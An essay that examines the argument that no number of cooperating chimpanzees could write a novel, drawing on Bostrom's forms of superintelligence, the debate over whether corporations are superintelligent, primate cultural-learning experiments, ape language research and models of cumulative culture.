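# Can many limited agents do what one capable mind does? The claim that chimpanzee organisations will never write a novel

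## What does the claim about chimpanzees and novels assert?

The claim that no organisation of chimpanzees will ever write a novel concerns the limits of collective intelligence, a group's ability to solve problems together. The idea is that some achievements depend on how able the individual members are, and that neither adding members nor improving their teamwork can make up for a lack of ability. On this view, even a billion chimpanzees could not write a novel, though one person can.

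The claim comes up in debates about the future of artificial intelligence, as a reply to people who argue that superintelligences already exist. A superintelligence is a mind or system that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of mental work. These people point out that a large company or a civilisation can do things no single person could and seems to pursue goals of its own, and they conclude that humanity already has a good deal of experience of living with superintelligence. The reply is that companies and civilisations are made up of humans, and if chimpanzees cannot reach the human level by banding together, perhaps humans cannot reach the level of a far more capable machine that way either.

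It is unclear who first made the point using chimpanzees and novels, but similar remarks are documented. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post by the user sbenthall on the forum LessWrong, quotes a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser said that organisations are not usually the best at music, AI research, the stock market or "composing novels". In the same conversation he used humans and chimpanzees to illustrate what he meant by intelligence, the power to achieve one's goals in a wide range of environments.

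A similar but older argument concerns the speed of a mind instead of the number of minds. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked on a mailing list whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's brain would. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that a dog whose mind ran on a computer "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia", because running a mind faster lets it solve more problems in a given time but doesn't improve its ability to find good solutions.

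Testing the claim requires a definition of "novel". A workable one is a long, coherent, original narrative that readers accept as a novel. Requiring coherence rules out random typing, which can produce long but incoherent text, and requiring originality rules out copying an existing book. The book need not be good, because readers only have to recognise it as a novel.

### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

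Most of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from chapter 3 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where he distinguishes three ways a system might outdo the human mind.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation (a working software copy of a human brain) that runs a million times faster than the original and does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. At ten thousand times human speed, such a mind would see a dropped teacup take several hours to fall to the carpet.

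EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform every current cognitive system across a wide range of general fields. Existing companies and states are current cognitive systems, so none of them can qualify. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* treats corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence, but notes that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more powerful than today's groups.

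Quality superintelligence is the form most relevant to the chimpanzee claim. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind "but qualitatively much more intelligent". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, such a system could do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

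An obvious objection to this comparison is that the human lead over other animals might come from a huge and long-running society rather than from better brains. Bostrom replies that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond those of other clever animals, even without a giant society behind them. This is a reasonable answer, but even a small band inherits a language and a stock of techniques from its ancestors, so the example doesn't rule out inherited culture as the source of the lead.

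*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective one could do, at least as well, since one fast mind can work through the parts of a task in turn without having to communicate with others. Combined with Sandberg's dog example, this gives a quick argument for the chimpanzee claim. If running a dog's mind a million times faster gives it no new kinds of ability, a million dogs working together should gain none either. The argument is weakest where variety matters, because members of a group may know different things and try different approaches. *Superintelligence 5* raises this as a possible exception but adds that a single fast system could also take varied approaches at different times, though it is unclear whether a fast dog could.

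Bostrom also distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building or becoming something more capable. For example, a company whose staff could never think a certain thought might still build a machine that could. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, but Bostrom takes their indirect reach to be the same because each could eventually create the others. The chimpanzee claim is about direct reach, meaning what the chimpanzees could write themselves.

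### Are corporations superintelligent already?

Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, gave an academic version of the view that superhuman agents are already here. He thought the risk of robots taking over the world was very small, and argued that people overlook corporations, which he described as "artificial creatures that participate as intelligent agents in our society". *The other superintelligence* extends this view to whole cultures. Its author cannot think of a reasonable definition of "intelligent agent" that would exclude a human collective.

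Likeness of this kind does not settle much about machines. Scott Alexander, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), took issue with an article in which the writer Ted Chiang had compared superintelligent AI to capitalism. Alexander accepted that both pursue a goal relentlessly and disregard the rest of what people value. He denied that this gave anyone a reason to dismiss AI. Stars resemble fusion power plants too, and nobody infers that fusion plants will never exist. (Several of his readers objected that Chiang's real subject was capitalism, and that he was not arguing about AI at all.)

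MacIver argues in *How to build a superintelligence* that groups of people "are superintelligences", because they reason and can do things significantly beyond any individual. He says humans have been able to build them for about 100,000 years, but hardly anyone designs them on purpose. He cites an experiment by the design researcher Nigel Cross in which people played the part of the computer in a computer-aided design system. It worked much better when the "computer" produced ideas and the humans criticised them than the other way round. According to MacIver, the researchers built in a day something in some ways better than anything designers have used since, and then threw it away. *The UFAI among us* similarly complains that companies pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly, and are even worse at adding up small correlations.

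AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* goes about it more systematically. It lists ways in which a group might beat an individual:

- Members can work side by side, as when ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one.
- They can specialise, so that a hospital treats far more kinds of illness than any one doctor could.
- They can teach each other what they would otherwise have to discover alone.
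- They can catch each other's mistakes, or average their guesses so that random errors cancel.

AI Impacts then reviews a handful of experiments, most of which favour groups. In a 1932 study, Shaw gave reasoning problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups succeeded much more often. When a group rejected a suggestion, the suggestion was usually wrong, and the person who rejected it was usually not the one who had made it. But nobody solved the last two problems. In 1938, Thorndike found that groups were better than individuals at completing vocabulary items and limericks and at solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords, the task on his list closest to composing a whole work. In 1952, Taylor and Faust found that groups beat individuals at twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. All of these experiments compare a few people with one person of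 about the same ability, so they are good evidence that grouping helps but almost no evidence about whether a group can close a large gap in ability. AI Impacts also asks whether there are measures on which organisations have not even reached the human level, and observes that "written by a committee" is an insult.

The best-known reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of the debate, on Arbital, a reference site that carried much of his writing on AI. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* grants that companies are strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can surely design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. On other work, a company performs anywhere from below human level to the level of a very good human. Arbital's example is a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010. It could let its strongest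 player play, but it could not get far above that player's level, so it would lose to the world champion (Arbital also cites Garry Kasparov's win at chess over a team drawn from the whole world). A company also has no basic speed advantage over its staff. Some problems may also need what Arbital calls "one BIG brain", with far more traffic between its parts than people can manage by talking.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* turns this into a test. An agent is efficient relative to you, in some domain, if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict in advance. Short-term share prices come close to being efficient, since anyone who claims to reliably predict ten per cent moves is almost certainly wrong. Companies are far less efficient. Their share prices often jump when they dismiss a chief executive or drop a policy that many traders had known for years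 to be a mistake. If outsiders can see a company's errors, the company is not efficient, and Arbital concludes that it is not a superintelligence.

A commenter on that page replied, rightly it seems, that being "smarter in every way" than humans is enough for many interesting consequences but necessary for almost none of them, so a company could fail the test and still be superhuman in ways that matter. The argument also gives limited support to the chimpanzee claim, because visible mistakes show that a company is badly run but don't show that no better way of running it exists. MacIver's complaint is that people have barely looked for one.

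Another reply concerns how groups get ideas. Suppose that each member proposes one idea, that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that the group always keeps the best. Ten independent proposals yield, on average, a best idea of about 131. A hundred yield about 150, a thousand about 165, and a million about 197. The best idea keeps improving as the group grows, but each gain takes many times more people than the last. Real groups do worse because colleagues tend to have the same ideas and because somebody must recognise the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that an expert commentator at first took for a mistake, and a committee of strong players might well have rejected it.

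A group that chooses among its members' ideas can do no better than the best of those ideas, which is the usual moral. But the bell curve has no upper end, so in this model a large enough group eventually reaches any level. There is a hard ceiling only if we also assume that some ideas have no chance of occurring to any member. Choosing among finished proposals is also just one way to organise a group, and members who build on each other's half-formed ideas can produce something that none of them proposed.

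Sbenthall made a different objection to Muehlhauser, that we should judge an organisation only by the skills its goals require. An oil company is no worse for being unable to compose. This does not quite work as a defence of organisations in general, because a chess program has every skill its one goal requires and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that. Sbenthall also counted an organisation's computers as part of it, so that skull size no longer limits its thinking. That fairly describes modern firms, but it changes the subject. The chimpanzee claim is about what the members of a group can do by combining, and a firm that owns a warehouse of capable machines has added members of another kind.

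### The claim in symbols, and three readings of it

Much of this disagreement is about how a group is organised, and the chimpanzee claim leaves exactly that open. A little notation makes the gap visible. Take agents of some fixed kind, where an agent is anything that perceives, chooses and acts. Let *C*(*n*, *O*, *T*) be the set of tasks that *n* such agents can do under organisation *O* in time *T*. The organisation is the set of rules that settle who does what, who tells whom, and how the parts go together. With *w* for the writing of a novel and chimpanzees for the agents, the claim is:

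*w* ∉ *C*(*n*, *O*, *T*) for every *n*.

"Can do" has to mean something like "would do with a reasonable probability". Otherwise one chimpanzee at a keyboard would count as able to write a novel, because its chance of hitting the right keys is not zero.

If an organisation can leave surplus members idle, adding members never removes a task from the set of tasks it can do. The claim is that this set never grows to include writing a novel, however many members are added. This is much stronger than saying that each new member contributes less than the one before.

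The formula covers every *n*, but it has nothing in front of *O* or *T*. Filling in those blanks gives three quite different claims.

One reading is about the *unaided group*. *O* covers only organisations that chimpanzees could set up and keep running themselves, and *T* is too short for their abilities to change. This is probably how most people understand the claim, and we can test it directly by watching chimpanzees.

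Another reading is about the *arranged group*, in which *O* may be any organisation, including one that somebody more capable than the members has designed and perhaps enforces. Mild versions of this are common in human life. The staff of a fast-food restaurant may not know how to devise a restaurant chain, yet they can make a standard hamburger by following a plan from head office. On this reading, the claim is that no possible scheme of training, signals and rewards would get chimpanzees to write a novel. A single scheme that worked would refute it, and watching chimpanzees in a forest could not establish it. However, if the designer's plan already contained the story, the novel's author would be the designer rather than the chimpanzees.

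The remaining reading is about a *changing population*, where *T* is long enough for culture or evolution to change what the members can do. The word "ever" in the usual wording suggests this reading, but the claim looks weak under it. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that wrote nothing, and some of its descendants have written novels. A defender can fairly answer that the agents were meant to be of a fixed kind, and that whatever finally writes the book will no longer be a chimpanzee. But then the claim is only about chimpanzees as they are now, and "ever" adds nothing to it.

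The arranged claim implies the unaided one, because the organisations that chimpanzees could set up themselves are among all the possible ones. But showing that chimpanzees never produce anything like a novel by themselves doesn't show that no arrangement of them could produce one. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Are corporations superintelligent*, a reader suggests much the same distinction for humans, between many minds that merely work in parallel and many minds whose work is well organised. It is unclear how far such organisation could go, but the commenter sees no reason why clever enough organisation of human-level minds could not achieve depth.

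### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument from chimpanzees to superintelligence runs like this:

1. A single human can write a novel, and a single chimpanzee cannot.
2. No number of chimpanzees, working together, can write one either.
3. So there are differences in individual ability that numbers and organisation cannot make up for.
4. A machine could one day stand to humans roughly as humans stand to chimpanzees.
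5. So there may be tasks that such a machine could do and that no number of humans, working together, could do.
6. Corporations and civilisations consist of humans working together.
7. So they may be no match for such a machine, and experience with them may be a poor guide to it.

Nobody disputes the first step, and the sixth needs only the condition that the organisations do not already run on capable machines. The argument depends mainly on steps 2 and 4. Step 4 is an analogy, and even people who accept that something important separates humans from chimpanzees disagree about what it is. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that clever animals do not generally dominate less clever ones (lions and leopards kill chimpanzees) and suggests that human dominance reflects a qualitative divide rather than a general rule that the smarter side wins. That leaves open whether there is another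 divide above the human level. A human version of step 2 would be that ten thousand average physicists could not have done Einstein's work, but people find that much harder to judge than the claim about chimpanzees, which is presumably why the argument uses chimpanzees.

It also matters which reading of step 2 the argument uses. Humans have no more capable species to design their institutions, so the fair comparison for step 5 is between unaided groups, each working under arrangements its own members could make. This helps the argument, because the unaided claim is easier to defend. It also exposes a difference between the two cases, since humans can study their own institutions, write down rules and redesign them, and may have a far larger stock of possible organisations to draw on. The argument does not need the arranged reading, so a scheme for extracting a novel from trained chimpanzees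 would not by itself refute it. It does need evidence about how far chimpanzees get when they cooperate under their own arrangements.

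## What can chimpanzees achieve together, and where do they stop?

Chimpanzee groups already have a stock of skills, which differs from one community to the next. Some communities in West Africa crack nuts with stones, and others fish for termites with plant stems. Whether the claim holds for unaided chimpanzees depends largely on whether a group's stock of skills can grow.

Human groups become more capable through cumulative culture, in which people learn from one another and skills build up beyond what any individual could invent alone. If chimpanzee groups had this too, even very slow progress might eventually add up to large gains, and a larger group would have more inventors to draw on. Without it, each new member mostly rediscovers what the others already know.

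### A puzzle box with three stages

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, built a box to test this. Sliding a door aside released a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still and released the best. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got increasingly large stickers. Every stage had two sets of controls, so two individuals could work at the same time while others watched.

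The researchers gave the box to 74 chimpanzees in eight groups in Texas, to a group of capuchin monkeys in Strasbourg (22 animals in one year and 18 the next), and to 35 Scottish nursery children aged three and four. Four of the chimpanzee groups had the box for 30 hours each. Of their 33 members, one reached the third stage and four more reached the second, although every group had seen several of its members solve the first. In each of the other four groups, the researchers trained one female to work all three stages and then returned her as a demonstrator, but this helped very little. In 53 hours, two of the capuchins reached the second stage and none reached the third. In two and a half hours, 15 of the 35 children reached the third stage.

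Dean and colleagues used the same data to compare eight explanations for the gap. They found no support for four: that thieves discourage the animals that do the work, that dominant animals monopolise the box, that nobody pays attention to low-ranking inventors, and that animals stop exploring once they have a solution that works. That left teaching, language, imitation and generosity. The researchers counted 23 cases of one child directly teaching another, always using words, and 215 times when a child gave away a reward. They saw no chimpanzee or capuchin do either. The chimpanzees did learn from each other at the first stage, but not at the higher ones.

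How the chimpanzees worked matters more to the claim about novels than their scores do. A group gains from its size only if its members pass on what they learn, and above the first stage these chimpanzees behaved much like separate animals working at the same box.

One chimpanzee reached the third stage without a demonstrator, so the experiment doesn't show that this stage is beyond chimpanzees. Thirty hours is also short compared with the decades over which a wild tradition might develop. The primatologist Victoria Horner, quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, thought that humans were much better at cumulative culture but that the data did not show chimpanzees to have none. The explanation for the children's success is also less settled than their scores, and a later follow-up, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural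 learning*, is subtitled "case not closed".

### The zone of latent solutions

The comparative psychologist Claudio Tennie has proposed a more general account of why ape culture doesn't build up, which he and his colleagues call the zone of latent solutions. The zone is the set of skills that members of a species can each invent alone if conditions are right. According to the hypothesis, apes can learn from each other where to look and which objects are worth handling, but they don't copy know-how, meaning the way a thing is done. An apparent tradition would then be a series of separate reinventions, which become more likely when apes see others handling the same materials.

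If that is right, a chimpanzee group can never acquire a skill that no member could have acquired alone. Adding members would make some skills appear sooner but would add no new ones, except for tasks that need several pairs of hands. This is close to the unaided claim, plus a mechanism that would explain it.

Nut cracking has been the main test case. *Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated* (Koops, Soumah and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at Seringbara in Guinea, where the chimpanzees do not crack nuts although some of their neighbours do. The researchers left out palm nuts with stones, a bunch of palm fruit, palm nuts already cracked open, and nuts of another species with stones. Parties of chimpanzees visited 35 times and explored the materials 11 times, but no animal cracked a nut. In the University of Zurich's *Cracking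 Chimpanzee Culture*, Koops interprets this to mean that chimpanzees need a model to learn from, which would make their culture more like human culture than people usually assume.

Critics replied that these chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts. Studies of captive chimpanzees have not settled the matter either. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* reports that none of its animals cracked nuts with tools, but notes that a chimpanzee called Mawa did so in an earlier experiment, apparently without anyone to copy. The researchers in that experiment had assumed from his speed that he had done it before. The later paper concludes that both hypotheses are still open.

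*Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* summarises a further experiment, in which five chimpanzees tested alone invented part of a sequence for modifying and using a tool, but not all of it. In a group that had no trained demonstrator, some individuals eventually found the whole sequence. So a skill that a few animals fail to invent may still be invented by some members of a somewhat larger number.

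### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

A cleaner test needs a skill that chimpanzees want to learn but have not invented despite having plenty of time to do so. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. To get a few peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball into a hole in it, and then let the drawer close.

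For three months the machines stood in the enclosures with about 75 balls lying around each of them, and no chimpanzee operated one. The chimpanzees were interested, since each group once broke the lid off and ate the peanuts. Thieves took many of the recordings, so the evidence for how often the chimpanzees tried rests partly on the researchers' memories. The machines stayed for another eight months with only occasional checks, and the keepers never found a ball inside.

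The researchers then trained one female from each group for about 20 minutes a day over eight days. Over the following two months, each group had 39 two-hour sessions with its demonstrator, and 14 of the other chimpanzees learned the skill. A female called Rachel watched nine successes and went on to work the machine 926 times, while another, Maggie, watched 289 and never learned. To check whether the chimpanzees had learned from others, van Leeuwen and colleagues compared the order in which they succeeded with the record of who had watched whom. By their most cautious estimate, a chimpanzee that had watched ten successes learned at more than five times the rate of one that had watched none.

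This counts against the zone of latent solutions but doesn't refute it. A defender can say that three months and 66 animals are not enough to show that a skill lies outside the zone. The learners could also have picked up only that the balls and the drawer mattered, and worked out the rest themselves. Van Leeuwen and colleagues admit that their design can't distinguish this from copying know-how, and that some of the component actions may come naturally to chimpanzees.

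*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024), published the same day, reports a parallel result for an animal with a far smaller brain. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one, which turned a lid and uncovered sugar solution. Three colonies without a demonstrator had closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened a box. The experimenters couldn't train demonstrators until they put a temporary reward under the blue tab. But when 15 untrained bees foraged alongside trained ones, 5 learned the whole sequence without getting a reward for the first step. Two of the 5 went on to open ten or more boxes.

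If bumblebees can learn a skill they could not have invented, then such learning is probably not the hard part of cumulative culture. The hard part in both experiments was inventing the skill, which humans did. The results therefore show that an unaided group can spread and keep a skill that is beyond its ordinary members, but not that the group can invent one.

The failure of a few dozen chimpanzees is still weak evidence about what a few thousand could do. Suppose that each chimpanzee independently had a 1 in 200 chance of discovering how to work the machine in three months. There would then be about a 72 per cent chance that all 66 failed, as they did in the study by van Leeuwen and colleagues. In a group of a thousand, at least one would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, and one may be enough if the others can copy it. Chimpanzees in a group watch each other, so their chances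 are not really independent, but a larger group would still be more likely to include a rare inventor.

For skills to build up, though, the others also have to give up what they already do. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes chimpanzees that were taught a laborious way of getting a token out of a puzzle box and then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched while the old method still worked. When the researchers made the old method much worse, most of the animals that had watched a knowledgeable chimpanzee switched, and when the original set-up came back, most of these combined steps they already knew into a better method. So chimpanzees can improve on a routine, but they tend to do so when it stops working well. In a group like that, many inventions would not spread even if the members were able to copy them.

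Chimpanzees also don't seem to learn some skills from demonstrations at all. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* describes four sanctuary chimpanzees that failed in six conditions with different kinds of social information. Four animals is a very small sample, and it was humans who chose sharp stones as something a chimpanzee might want to make.

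The case for cumulative culture in the wild comes mainly from the primatologist Christophe Boesch. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes his argument that nut cracking, honey extraction and underground termite fishing look like local additions to a more widely shared repertoire. Nobody watched the additions happen, so their history is inferred from present-day differences. If Boesch is right, wild chimpanzees have accumulated a little culture over a very long time, and the question is why they haven't accumulated more.

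### Signs and calls

A novel is made of language, and the most direct way to find out whether chimpanzees can use language is to try to teach them one. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace tried this with a young chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned about 125 signs from American Sign Language. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace et al., 1979) analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's sign combinations. The researchers at first thought they had found the beginnings of grammar, because some signs, such as the one for "more", tended to occur in a particular position. But when they studied the videotapes, they found that Nim's teachers had prompted most of his signing by what they had just signed themselves, and that he interrupted them far more than a child interrupts an adult. His longest recorded utterance, a request for an orange, was sixteen signs long but used only five different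 signs.

Other researchers objected to the way Nim had been taught. He had a long succession of teachers, who often drilled him in a bare classroom. When O'Sullivan and Yeager later filmed him in more relaxed conversation, he signed more spontaneously. This is a fair reply to the charge that he merely echoed people, but it is weaker evidence that he had grammar, because he could ask for food spontaneously without using any.

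The best evidence for the apes concerns their understanding of language. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave the bonobo Kanzi 660 spoken English requests, many of them deliberately odd so that he couldn't guess from habit, and he carried out about 70 per cent correctly. Bonobos are a separate species, as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and Kanzi produced far less language than he understood.

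How apes use symbols among themselves matters more for a claim about organisations. In another of Savage-Rumbaugh's experiments, two chimpanzees called Sherman and Austin learned to ask each other for tools by pressing symbols on a keyboard. One would see where food was and which tool he needed to reach it, the other would hand the tool over, and they would share the food. Roger Fouts and his colleagues reported that a young chimpanzee called Loulis picked up about fifty signs from signing chimpanzees while the humans around him used almost none. Here, as with the drawer and the peanuts, chimpanzees passed on a human invention, but no group is known to have turned borrowed signs into a richer system.

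Wild apes' calls have more structure than researchers used to think. *Extensive compositionality in bonobos* (Berthet and colleagues, 2025) analysed 700 calls and call combinations recorded from wild bonobos, along with more than 300 features of the situation each time. It found four pairings whose meaning depended on the meanings of the parts, and in three of these one call seemed to modify the other, roughly as an adjective modifies a noun. *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion* (Girard-Buttoz and colleagues, 2025) found that wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast pair calls in several ways, so that a pair may add two meanings together, narrow one down or mean something new.

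These findings weaken the old view that ape calls are fixed signals that never combine. They document pairs of calls that animals use in their immediate situation. A storyteller must compose statements of any length about absent people and events, and neither the wild calls nor the taught signs are close to that.

### Weighing evidence, alone and together

Chimpanzees do much better at reasoning. Researchers tested whether chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda change their minds for good reasons, and published the findings in *Science* in October 2025. The University of Portsmouth's *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs when presented with new evidence* (2025) names Utrecht University as the project leader. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes five experiments, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees. *Rational Belief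 Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference summary of research with closely matching designs, gives more of the numbers.

In the basic set-up, an experimenter hid food in one of two places and gave the chimpanzee a clue pointing to one of them. The clue was either weak, such as a rattling box, or strong, such as a clear view of the food. The chimpanzee chose, got a clue for the other place, and chose again. Fifteen chimpanzees did this in two experiments, and in both they switched significantly more often when the first clue was weak. They also responded more to new clues than to repeated ones. According to 404 Media, shaking the same box a second time changed their choices less than dropping a second piece of food into it.

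In the most demanding experiment, new information undermined a chimpanzee's original clue without pointing to the other box. A chimpanzee might choose a box because it saw an apple through blurry glass, then learn that the "apple" was a picture glued to a screen. Or it might choose a box because it rattled, then see a stone come out. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports a version with 22 chimpanzees, who switched boxes more often when the new information undermined the original clue than when it left the clue intact. It is hard to explain this as simply following the latest signal, because that signal did not favour the other box.

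In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), chimpanzees could swap their choice of cup for a smaller but certain reward, and did so more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. When they learned what was in the cup they hadn't chosen, they adjusted their choice accordingly. Apes may also keep track of what others wrongly believe, which a fiction writer has to do for a whole cast. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* discusses an eye-tracking experiment on about 40 apes, 29 of which gave usable data. Most looked first at the place where a mistaken human was about to search. The experiment measured only glances during a short scene, so it doesn't show whether an ape could think about such a mistake at leisure.

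The evidence that chimpanzees can reason together is mixed. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain and colleagues found that apes go back and check when two equally strong pieces of physical evidence conflict. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, lenses in the windows of two boxes made the food inside look bigger or smaller depending on which side the chimpanzee looked from, and chimpanzees that got conflicting views peeked in from the top before deciding. In a second experiment, the conflict came from a partner that had seen the contents and pointed to the other box. The chimpanzees ignored this conflict, whereas young children would have looked again.

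The 2026 summary reports a social experiment with somewhat better results. Twenty-two chimpanzees chose a location and then watched a competitor choose the opposite one. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did, though the result only just reaches conventional statistical significance (p = 0.043). Perhaps chimpanzees learn from what a rival goes after but don't take a partner's pointing as advice, which would explain both findings. If so, they would miss much of what makes human groups better than their members. The people in Shaw's groups caught each other's mistakes, which only works if members reconsider when a colleague objects.

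Jan Engelmann, a co-author of the *Science* study, suggests something similar in his interview with 404 Media. He and his colleagues suspect that human rationality is special because it is social, since people weigh evidence together and can consult thinkers who died thousands of years ago.

### Pulling together

Chimpanzees can cooperate. In *How chimpanzees cooperate in a competitive world*, Suchak and colleagues (2016) gave a group of 11 adults an apparatus that released food only when two or three of them pulled at the same time. The whole group was present, so any animal could steal the food or push a worker aside. The chimpanzees still cooperated 3,565 times, at least five times as often as they competed. They protested at thieves and stopped working with them, and dominant animals sometimes defended others against freeloaders.

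This counts as organisation under the unaided reading, because the chimpanzees enforced it themselves. But it is very simple, since they all do the same thing at the same moment and eat straight afterwards. Boesch has described hunts in the Taï forest in which some animals seem to drive the prey and others to block its escape. That would be a real division of labour, but other researchers doubt that the hunters have a shared plan. Even if Boesch is right, the animals are all reacting to one monkey that they all want to catch. Nobody has seen chimpanzees make different parts of something at different times and then put them together.

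### What a novel would need

None of this research shows that a chimpanzee group could never write a novel. Most of it compares a few dozen animals over hours or months, and a failure under those conditions might reflect poor motivation or bad teaching. To show that something is impossible, researchers would have to find a limit that every route to the goal runs into, such as a cap on how many signs a chimpanzee can combine, and then show that neither training nor company can lift it. They have not done that. But the unaided claim doesn't need a proof of impossibility to be a good bet, because a novel calls for many abilities at once and chimpanzee groups have yet to show any of the following:

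- A language that can describe any event, including one that never happened. People have spent years trying to teach apes such a language, and the apes' own output consists mostly of short requests.
- A lasting record. Nobody has reported a chimpanzee leaving marks for another to read later, and without that (or a very good memory for recited text) the first chapter is gone before the second begins.
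- A story, with characters who want different things and are wrong about different things. Apes seem to anticipate one person's mistake in a scene they are watching, but nobody has seen them make up such a scene.
- Separate pieces of work that fit a common plan. Researchers have seen joint effort many times, and possibly different roles in a hunt, but no joint product of this kind.
- Repeated improvement on what others have made. Dean and colleagues tested this over three stages, and one chimpanzee in 33 got to the end without a trained demonstrator. In the wild there is only Boesch's inference.
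- Editing, which takes both an eye for the better version and a willingness to drop the worse one. Chimpanzees judge evidence about food well, but they tend to stick with a method that works, and no experiment has asked them to judge a text.
- Persistence without pay. In the puzzle-box and pulling experiments a success brought food almost at once, whereas a novel takes months and feeds nobody until it is finished, if then.

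## Does a human novelist work alone?

To write a novel, chimpanzee groups would need many things that no single human could create either. A novelist learns her language and alphabet from other people, and she reads their novels before writing her own. The argument that one human can write a novel and one chimpanzee cannot therefore compares two animals with very different cultural inheritances. If this inheritance explains the difference, the claim about chimpanzees is evidence of how much groups can do, although it is meant to show what they cannot do.

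### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventions don't depend on a lone genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on one particular neuron. They describe a society as a collective brain whose members copy one another, especially those who seem most successful. Over generations, this copying produces tools and techniques that no member could have designed alone. New ideas come from lucky accidents, combinations of old ideas, and small improvements. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace, who arrived at natural selection separately, had both read Malthus and travelled widely among islands.

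The argument also applies to novels. People have probably had brains much like ours for the last 50,000 years, but writing is only about 5,000 years old and long prose fiction about 2,000, so for about 96 per cent of that time nobody wrote a novel. Even the words a novelist can use depend on the community. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite research on Polynesian languages which found that larger populations were more likely to gain new words and less likely to lose old ones.

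A long story seems to require a tradition, though it may not require writing. In 1935 the scholar Milman Parry and his assistants took down an epic of more than 12,000 lines from Avdo Međedović, a singer in Montenegro who could not read or write. Međedović had expanded it from a much shorter version that he had heard read aloud, using stock phrases and scenes that generations of singers had worked out before him. Someone who grew up without language would have had neither the story nor the means to tell it.

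One part of the case for collective brains fits novels badly. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, which suggests that the ideas behind it were already circulating. A particular novel depends on its author much more than calculus depended on Newton, since nobody but George Eliot was about to write *Middlemarch*. But the claim is that chimpanzee organisations will never write any novel at all, and other people would still have written novels if Eliot had never lived.

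### Does a bigger population keep more skills?

In 2004 Henrich published a model of why numbers might matter. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Copying loses something, so the typical learner falls short of that person's skill by an amount α. But learners vary, by an amount β, and a few do better than the person they copied, through luck or insight. If there are *N* learners and their results follow a particular lopsided bell curve (the Gumbel distribution), the best skill in the population changes in each generation by an average of

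β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α.

Skill therefore builds up if the number of learners, *N*, is above a critical size of e^(α/β − 0.577), and decays if *N* is below it. The critical size is about 83 learners when the typical loss (α) is five times the spread (β), about 12,400 when the loss is ten times the spread, and about 270 million when it is twenty times.

Taken literally, this formula counts against the claim about chimpanzees, because it implies that a large enough population of poor learners would still build up skills. However, the critical size grows so fast as learners get worse that this possibility hardly matters for very poor ones. At a ratio of fifty, the critical size is about three thousand billion billion, and every one of those learners would need a good view of the best performer. The model also assumes that a lucky learner can outdo the teacher by any amount, however improbable,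 which may be false of real animals.

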